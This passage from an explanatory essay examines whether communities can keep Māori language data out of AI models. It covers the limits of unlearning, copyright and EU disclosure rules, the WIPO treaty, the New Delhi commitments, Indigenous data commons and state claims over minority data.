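where the gradient shows how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, and η sets the size of the step. When the fishing story comes up, it shifts a very large number of parameters by tiny amounts. The next examples shift them again, starting from the values that the story helped to set. Even a developer who had recorded the story's own change couldn't simply subtract it, because every later step would have been slightly different without it. The only sure method of removal is to train the model again from the beginning with the story left out.

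A community usually can't prove that the story was in the training data, either. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an outsider can tell which texts a model was trained on. The method beat chance, but in realistic conditions, given one text from the training data and one from outside it, it would pick the right one less than 70 per cent of the time. That is poor evidence for a lawsuit about a single recording, though a community with thousands of recordings might combine the weak evidence from each.

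In mmitchell's *Māori language governance & removal*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a user asked for OpenAI's Whisper models to be retrained without Māori. A member of the site's staff replied that only OpenAI could do this, because only OpenAI had the data. He suggested blocking Māori transcripts instead. Whisper predicts a marker for the language before it transcribes anything, and a user can set the probability of the Māori marker to zero. The model would then produce no Māori transcripts, but its parameters would be unchanged, and anyone could run it without the block.

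Developers have tried to find something cheaper than retraining and more thorough than a block. Most unlearning methods train the finished model further, to do worse on some text without damaging the rest. A simple version minimises

loss on the text to keep − λ × loss on the text to forget

where λ sets how strongly the model should forget. Afterwards the model usually fails questions about the unwanted text. The difficulty is that it may still contain the information.

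| Work | What the researchers did after unlearning | What came back |
|---|---|---|
| *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) | Retrained the model on some of the forgotten facts and tested it on others | 88 per cent of the original accuracy |
| *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) | Stored each parameter less precisely, using 4 bits | Retained knowledge rose from 21 to 83 per cent |

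Deeb and Roger chose facts that can't be inferred from one another, so the retraining must have uncovered knowledge that was still in the model. The result on 4-bit storage is more troubling, because the knowledge can return without anyone trying to recover it. People routinely compress models this way to fit them on cheaper machines, as the Waikato team did. Unlearning changes the parameters only slightly, and rounding them can undo the change.

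Leaving data out from the start is far more reliable. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text about biological weapons out of the pretraining data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models still lacked this knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text. They could use the information if it was in the prompt, however, so filtering doesn't stop a chatbot that searches the web from finding the fishing story and repeating it.

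These experiments concern facts and passages. A community might want a model to forget its whole language, which is harder to define, since Māori place names and loanwords are part of New Zealand English. Removing data from one model also doesn't change other models already trained on its output. A developer can use Whisper to transcribe Māori television and train a chatbot on the transcripts, and deleting Māori from Whisper afterwards wouldn't affect the chatbot. As the experiments on preferences showed, a smaller model can also pick up traits from a larger one's answers even when those answers never mention the relevant subject.

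A community therefore has most of its power before anyone trains a model on the data. After that, it can ask a developer to stop offering a service or to leave the data out of the next model, but either request works only if the developer cooperates.

### What withholding costs

Speakers can lose out when a community refuses to let its data train a model. A Māori speaker who has trouble typing, for example, benefits from Whisper today, whatever she thinks of how it was trained. *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2024), a position paper led by Google researchers, lists communication across languages and language preservation among the possible benefits of including more languages. It also warns that collecting the data can repeat colonial exploitation.

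Secrecy can harm the community's own members too. *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* warns that people who hide knowledge from outsiders may also keep it from their descendants. Eighty-four per cent of the members of Te Hiku's five iwi live outside the far north, so an archive they could hear only in Kaitaia would be nearly useless to them. Te Hiku therefore puts recordings online on its own platform, accepting some risk of scraping in order to reach these members.

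How much a community loses by withholding its data depends on whether it can build an alternative. Te Hiku withheld its data from companies and still gave its people a speech recogniser, but it had government funding, an archive that went back decades and skilled staff. A community with 300 speakers and no radio station may have to choose between a company's tool and no tool.

Māori also disagree about openness. In about 2018 Taiuru argued, in *Can te reo Māori be digitally colonised?*, that no person or iwi owns the language and that people should use it everywhere. He saw a conflict of interest in Te Hiku's criticism of Lionbridge, an American translation company that was collecting Māori recordings, because both wanted to digitise the language. But in the same essay he warned that nobody can get a recorded voice back, and retold a story in which Māui traps his aunt's voice in a calabash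 and uses it to call a wind she had refused him. In 2023 he told Context that Indigenous peoples without sovereignty over their data would be "re-colonised".

The two positions can be reconciled. A person can want everyone to speak Māori and still object when a company sells products made from a particular elder's voice. The distinction also helps in deciding what to share. *Google Maps Learns to Speak Te Reo Māori with Greater Accuracy* (Tukaki, July 2026) reported that the Māori Language Commission had worked with Google on how its maps pronounce place names. Drivers hear those names every day, and mispronouncing them does public harm, so sharing is sensible. The case for sharing a family's genealogy or the location of its reefs is much weaker.

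Somebody still has to decide which material belongs in which group, and no language has a single owner who could decide. Smart and colleagues note that even the boundaries of a language community are hard to define. The commission is a government body, while Te Hiku answers to only five of the many iwi. If those five refuse to give a company Māori data, a speaker from another iwi could still give it a hundred hours of recordings, and the five would have no clear authority to object.

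## Data sovereignty in law and international agreements

In the past few years, Māori leaders, governments, companies and United Nations bodies have written documents about language data and AI, but with different aims. A performance rule requires developers to make models work better in a language or culture. An authority rule lets the community decide whether and how developers use its data. A company that used scraped broadcasts to improve its Māori speech recognition could satisfy a performance rule but break an authority rule.

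| Instrument | Who must follow it | What it requires | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iwi AI safeguards (2025) | Nobody, unless an agency or company adopts them | Checks for bias, open algorithms, a way to leave a harmful system | Nothing |
| Taiuru's framework (2026) | Nobody; Māori groups use it to judge a system | Respect for Māori custom and authority over data | The group can refuse the system |
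| Copyright law | Anyone who copies protected work in the country | Permission, unless an exception applies | The copyright owner can sue |
| EU AI Act, training-data summaries | Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU | A public summary of the training data | A fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| WIPO treaty (2024) | Countries that ratify it, once it is in force | Patent applicants must disclose where certain knowledge came from | Each country sets penalties, within limits |
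| New Delhi commitments (2026) | Companies that signed, voluntarily | Better tests in under-represented languages | Nothing |
| Incubator for Indigenous data commons (2026) | Nobody | Nothing; it offers training | Nothing |

### Frameworks that communities wrote

Te Kāhui Raraunga, the working arm of a group of iwi leaders focused on data, published its AI framework in October 2025. According to RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data* (2025), the framework's safeguards include regular monitoring for bias, clear accountability, transparent algorithms, and the ability to change or leave a system that proves prejudiced. In the framework, Te Kāhui Raraunga also asks the government for a single AI policy across all agencies, an independent monitoring body and a public register of the algorithms agencies use.

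These safeguards work better for a government department than for a foreign AI company. A department that buys software to sort benefit claims could include the right to leave in its contract. A foreign company that scrapes Māori radio has not signed a contract like this, so the framework gives it no reason to stop.

Te Kāhui Raraunga urged agencies to add the framework to their existing policies, but no agency or company appears to have announced doing so. Some agencies had already taken up related ideas. The *AI Governance Policy* (2025) of Te Papa, the national museum, recognises Māori data governance and refers to Te Kāhui Raraunga's earlier work. The *Māori Data Governance Strategy* (2024) of MFAT, the foreign ministry, includes a detailed definition of Māori data and a governance group.

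Most agencies are much further behind. Taiuru sent official information requests to 31 government departments and Crown agents. According to ARANZ's *A practical framework for implementing Māori AI and Data Governance and Sovereignty* (2026), most had no full-time staff for Māori data governance and no working definition of Māori data. No local council had any framework for it. An agency can't apply safeguards to Māori data until it can identify which of its records qualify, so adopting the iwi framework before then would achieve little.

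Taiuru's four-step method for such agencies includes labelling data as *tapu* (sacred or restricted), *noa* (ordinary) or *rāhui* (temporarily closed). His March 2026 framework, *He Tangata, He Karetao, He Ātārangi*, is for Māori communities. It helps them examine how an AI system collects, stores and uses information and whether Māori keep authority over their knowledge, according to Waatea News' AI-generated article *Indigenous AI Framework Offers Path for Māori* (2026).

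No government or company appears to have adopted this framework either, but an iwi choosing a chatbot for its schools can use the framework to reject one. The developer then loses a customer, though it can still train on Māori text and sell the chatbot to everyone else.

A third framework, reported from the Canadian AI institute Mila in July 2026, seems to exist only in the article's headline. *An Indigenous AI framework* (McLauchlan, 2026) describes a gathering in Montreal where Indigenous developers showed how smaller, open-source models could serve their communities' economic interests. It mentions no document that a government or company could adopt. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, attended and said that the Assembly of First Nations was developing its own recommendations. The federal government had given no concrete details of how it would protect Indigenous data sovereignty.

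Tribes in the United States have more legal power than iwi because they can make laws for their own land. Tallgrass Institute's *From Tribal Digital Sovereignty to Values-Aligned Due Diligence* reports a talk to investors by Traci Morris, who heads the Tribal Nations Policy Institute. Morris uses "tribal digital sovereignty" to mean a nation's authority over its data, models, legal codes, contracts and data centres. Unlike tribal law, contracts can bind a company outside the reservation, so a tribe that licenses recordings or leases land for a data centre could make consent a condition.

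Before buying a company's shares, investors could also ask whether it obtained consent. That would pressure companies that had never dealt with a tribe, but only if enough investors cared more about consent than returns.

### What copyright protects

Copyright is the only instrument in the table that lets a private party sue a developer directly, and authors have already used it. *Copyright law review targets AI 'trained' on creative works* (Sims, 2026) describes the American case *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites and agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion. But the judge held that buying printed books, scanning them and training on the scans was fair use, an American exception that allows some copying without permission.

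The outcome depended largely on how Anthropic got its copies, so it does little for a community that objects to the training itself. If a company bought a printed collection of an iwi's stories and trained a model on it, the same reasoning would probably allow the training.

New Zealand's fair dealing exceptions permit copying only for a short list of purposes, and the country has no general fair use exception. Sims considers it extremely unlikely that Anthropic's conduct would qualify as fair dealing. However, B2B News' *The gap between adoption and law is widening* points out that the Copyright Act 1994 does not expressly provide for generative AI, so the lawfulness of training is unresolved. Cabinet has asked the commerce minister to report on a possible framework by 31 March 2027. New Zealand law also applies mainly to copying in New Zealand, and most large models are trained elsewhere.

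AI companies have asked governments for copyright exceptions for text and data mining, the bulk copying of works for computer analysis. European law already permits some of this, as Victoria University of Wellington's *AI companies want copyright exemptions* (2025) notes. Under the EU's 2019 copyright directive, anyone with lawful access to a work may mine it unless the copyright owner, who may be a broadcaster rather than the speaker, has reserved the right. Research organisations may mine works for scientific research even if the owner objects. Sims reports that Australia and the United Kingdom considered similar exceptions but backed down after creators protested.

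Sims wants creators to receive fair payment when their work is used for training, and a market in licences would provide it. This would help a community that owns its recordings, because the community could refuse permission as well as charge for it. It would not help with knowledge that nobody legally owns, because that knowledge cannot be licensed.

### The gap around Te Hiku's database

New Zealand copyright protects sound recordings for at least 50 years, and it can protect a database as a compilation if compiling it took enough skill and judgement. The licence for Te Hiku's database of Māori speech also binds anyone who signs it. B2B News' *Treasury put Treaty obligations on the balance sheet* repeats a 2024 claim from the New Zealand news site Newsroom that the country's law cannot protect this database, which is too broad as a general statement.

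Copyright doesn't cover some of what the recordings contain, including the words of a language, the way a native speaker pronounces them and the location of a reef. The EU gives database makers a separate right that protects their investment in collecting the contents, but New Zealand has no equivalent. A developer that learned Māori pronunciation from Te Hiku's archive without publishing any recordings might have infringed copyright by copying them, but the law wouldn't recognise anything else it took as Te Hiku's.

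Copyright also treats Te Hiku as an ordinary owner, although Te Hiku calls itself a guardian. Copyright law would let a future board sell the recordings to an AI company. The iwi would have to rely on Te Hiku's own rules to prevent the sale, because copyright gives them no collective right as the people the recordings came from.

Māori lawyers have made a broader objection. In The Spinoff's *What happens to taonga Māori in the age of AI*, the intellectual property expert Lynell Tuffery Huria explains that copyright came from England, where people don't regard their language as a *taonga*, or treasure. Te reo Māori is a *taonga* in New Zealand, a status affirmed by a claim that six Māori brought in 1991 to the Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates breaches of the Treaty of Waitangi.

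Taonga status creates a duty for the state, but Māori can't use the Treaty of Waitangi to sue OpenAI. New Zealand's Treasury wrote in 2024 that the Crown must actively protect Māori interests in taonga, including language. If the government fails to do this, Māori can go to the Waitangi Tribunal, though the government can usually decline to follow its recommendations.

In 2025 New Zealand's culture ministry listed a new regulatory framework for AI-generated cultural content among its options, and the government's AI strategy said that officials were exploring ways to prevent commercial misuse of Māori cultural property. For now, companies have only advice, and they face no penalty for ignoring it. *Māori data and AI guidance for business*, published on data.govt.nz, tells businesses to work with Māori and to document how they use the data.

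B2B News expects government buyers to start asking suppliers about cultural property. Their questions could work faster than a new law, since a company that wants a contract has to answer them. But this is a forecast, and agencies that can't define Māori data would struggle to write the questions.

### Two laws about disclosure

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required companies that place a new general-purpose model on the European market to publish a summary of its training data. Companies have until August 2027 to do so for older models. In the European Commission's template, companies list the main datasets and, for scraped material, the top 10% of web domains by amount of content. Smaller companies can list fewer domains.

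Such a list could have helped the people at Te Hiku who asked where OpenAI had found 1,381 hours of Māori, but it would often have given them too little detail. If a listener had uploaded the fishing story to a video platform, the summary would list only the platform. The Commission's guidelines treat a model that only transcribes speech as too narrow to count as general-purpose, so the duty probably wouldn't apply to a new version of Whisper.

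The Act requires companies to have a policy for respecting copyright opt-outs, but it doesn't require them to ask a language community for anything. Only the Commission can impose the fine. A community that found its recordings in a summary would have evidence for a complaint or a copyright claim, which communities usually lack, but the copyright claim would still be subject to the limits of copyright law.

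In May 2024, member states of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, adopted a treaty that explicitly mentions Indigenous peoples. It covers patents on inventions based on genetic resources, such as plants, or on traditional knowledge associated with them. Applicants must disclose the country the resource came from or the people who provided the knowledge, or state that this is unknown. The treaty takes effect once 15 parties have joined.

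If the elder's story also mentioned a seaweed that heals wounds, and a company used a model to find that passage and develop a drug, a country that applied the treaty would require the company to name her people in its patent application. The treaty would not require the company to get their consent or share its profits with them. Countries must normally let applicants correct an omission, and they can't cancel a patent solely because the applicant failed to disclose the source, though they can penalize fraud.

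The treaty doesn't cover the rest of the story or the language she told it in, and it doesn't apply to training a model, which isn't a patent application. *Governing AI for the Cultural Commons* (Ashraf and S.) looks beyond intellectual property for ways to stop companies commercialising Indigenous knowledge without consent. This approach seems right, since neither copyright nor patent law was designed to let a group refuse the use of its knowledge.

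### The New Delhi commitments

AI companies have made one joint promise about languages and cultures, in the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the commitments on 19 February 2026, at the fourth in a series of international AI summits. *India's AI Trajectory* (2026), by the consultancy The Asia Group, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, along with the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket. The list may be incomplete, because it has eleven companies and Vaishnaw calls twelve people to the stage by first name in the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026).

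Vaishnaw introduced two commitments. One is to publish anonymous statistics on how people use AI. The other is titled "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations". According to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026), companies and governments will work together on "datasets, benchmarks, and expertise" for testing in under-represented languages and cultural contexts. Participants keep "flexibility" in their choice of tools and methods.

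That flexibility makes the promise easy to keep. A company could translate an English test into Hindi, run it, and report that it had strengthened its evaluations. The Asia Group says the usage statistics are due by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, but gives no deadline for the language tests. It expects companies to report progress through existing schemes such as the Hiroshima AI Process, in which developers voluntarily describe their practices.

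Nadkarni (2026), in *AI Impact Summit showcases global vision toward responsible AI*, mentions the common criticism that no binding instrument or accountability system supports the summit's initiatives. The computer scientist Stuart Russell was more hopeful, telling Fortune that any commitments at all were "a good sign" and that he hoped they would lead to binding international agreements (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Russell was thinking mainly of safety, and a binding duty to test models in more languages would be a modest first step towards it.

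Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, welcomed the language commitment as the first of its kind but warned that it could become "a mere box-checking exercise". Their example is tuberculosis, which is common in India and much rarer in many Western countries, so a health test translated from English may include few questions about it. A model could pass that test and still answer badly when a patient in Bihar describes a cough that has lasted a month.

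Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project have already developed a better test in this field, called Samiksha. They worked with Indian community health workers, who know how people ask about illness and what keeps them from getting care. The workers told the developers which terms patients use and how long they want answers to be.

Bhatia, Wisniak and their co-authors also want evaluators who are independent of the companies, legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith, and regular publication of the results. Some companies already give outside researchers access, but they choose the researchers themselves. If a company had to tell the health workers what it changed after a poor result, the workers would at least know whether their work had any effect.

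There is little public sign of joint follow-up so far. The Asia Group reports that Anthropic announced work on locally relevant evaluations with the Indian organisations Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI around the time of the summit. This fits the commitment, but doesn't show whether the other signatories are acting on it.

Communities would gain no authority even if every company kept its promise. The quoted wording encourages people to build datasets in under-represented languages but doesn't mention consent from the people whose speech or writing the datasets would contain. Better testing could therefore increase demand for community data.

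### UNESCO, Microsoft and data commons

UNESCO, Microsoft and The GovLab, a research centre on governance in New York, have started a project that does address authority. Their press release, reproduced in The Living Library's *New Commons Incubator Launches to Support Indigenous-Led Language and Cultural Data Commons*, defines a data commons as an arrangement in which a community decides together how people manage, access and use its data, and the benefits return to the community. Unlike Common Voice, such a commons could be closed to AI companies.

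The three organisations met Indigenous leaders, technology companies, foundations and researchers in New York on 22 September 2026, and UNESCO published conclusions on 21 October. AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026) summarises the conclusions as a call to move from including Indigenous peoples to giving them decision-making power from the earliest stages of design. It also stresses that neither the meeting nor the incubator creates a binding framework.

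The incubator will give five or six Indigenous-led projects six months of training and mentoring, after which the teams will present their proposals to possible funders. They will leave with a better plan and new contacts but may not have funding, and a commons needs money for servers and staff for decades. UNESCO itself says that such projects need sustained support.

Microsoft's role is awkward because it develops AI and would benefit from access to more languages. Its involvement could also be useful, because a community that wants to set terms for AI companies has to deal with them eventually. Verhulst, Harris and colleagues warn in *Navigating Indigenous Data Sovereignty in the Age of AI* that governance arrangements can become a means of top-down pressure when everyone has to use the same one. For example, a standard licence that suited Microsoft's lawyers might let a majority of members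 approve uses that one family's custom forbids. Whether the incubator avoids this will depend on whether a team can get funding for a commons that prohibits AI training altogether.

So far, AI companies have mostly agreed to rules about how well their models perform. Rules about who has authority over data are common in frameworks that communities wrote, but hardly anyone outside those communities has accepted a duty to follow them. The laws with real penalties mostly serve other purposes, such as paying authors or informing the public. Commercial interest probably explains much of this. Better tests help a company sell its model in India, whereas a duty to ask permission could leave it without the data.

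### When a state claims a minority's data

Governments have begun to make rules that give themselves authority over data, under the name of sovereign AI. At the New Delhi summit, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, included national sovereignty in his vision for AI and explained it, in Nadkarni's summary, as the principle that data belongs to its rightful owner. He was contrasting Indians with foreign companies. For a recording in a minority language, the principle doesn't specify whether the rightful owner is the speaker, the community or the Indian state.

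Other speakers at the summit also discussed sovereignty as a matter between countries. Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, wanted every organisation to control the on/off switch for its AI. Michael Kratsios, of the White House, argued that real sovereignty meant using the best technology to benefit one's people, and offered American technology for that purpose. Neither position would require a country to consult its minorities about their data.

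The best-documented example of the danger comes from Ili, a Kazakh autonomous prefecture in China's Xinjiang region, and predates the phrase "sovereign AI". Many residents of Ili are Kazakh or Uyghur, and in 2016 the authorities there began requiring applicants for travel documents to provide a DNA sample, fingerprints and a voice recording. Human Rights Watch reported in 2017 that police in Xinjiang had also bought systems for collecting voice samples from iFlytek, a Chinese speech-technology company.

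People who can't travel unless they give a recording haven't consented freely. Yet collecting the recordings satisfied every test of state data sovereignty, because a Chinese authority did it in China under Chinese rules. The recordings were collected to identify people, and there is no public evidence that they were used to train a language model. But a government that can demand recordings for one purpose can reuse them for another, and neither data localisation nor a locally built model would protect the speakers.

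A democratic state can cause a milder version of the same problem by reusing records it already holds. Kirikowhai Mikaere, the lead technician at Te Kāhui Raraunga, told RNZ that people had provided data but had not really given permission for its use in AI. A New Zealand agency could train a model on decades of school and health records. Most of the agencies that Taiuru asked had no full-time employee responsible for raising the question of permission.

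State control has advantages for minorities too. Few communities can pay for large models, and only states can pass laws that bind foreign companies. A government also needs some data about minorities to find out whether they get worse treatment from its services. But a state that has the power to protect a community's data often has its own reasons to use that data.

United Nations bodies have repeatedly asked states to share that power. UN DESA's *Ensuring Indigenous Peoples' rights in the age of AI* cites 2025 recommendations from the UN's forum on Indigenous issues that Indigenous peoples be meaningfully included in developing and governing AI. An opinion article in the UN's magazine, the UN Chronicle (United Nations, 2026), asks for more. It calls for data sovereignty to be a legal requirement, for Indigenous people to sit on the bodies that set standards and audit systems, and for communities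 to be able to keep some knowledge out of digital form. States face no penalty for ignoring the forum's recommendations or the article's proposals.

OpenAI's policy on local versions of ChatGPT limits how far a government can change the model's answers, but it doesn't determine whose recordings a government may collect at home. That requires a domestic rule that binds the state. The iwi framework's proposed monitoring body and public register would be a start, because people could see which agencies used Māori data and for what. Mikaere wants people to ask for consent, which would also require the law to let a community refuse. New Zealand's government would have to pass that law even though it would be inconvenient for the government.
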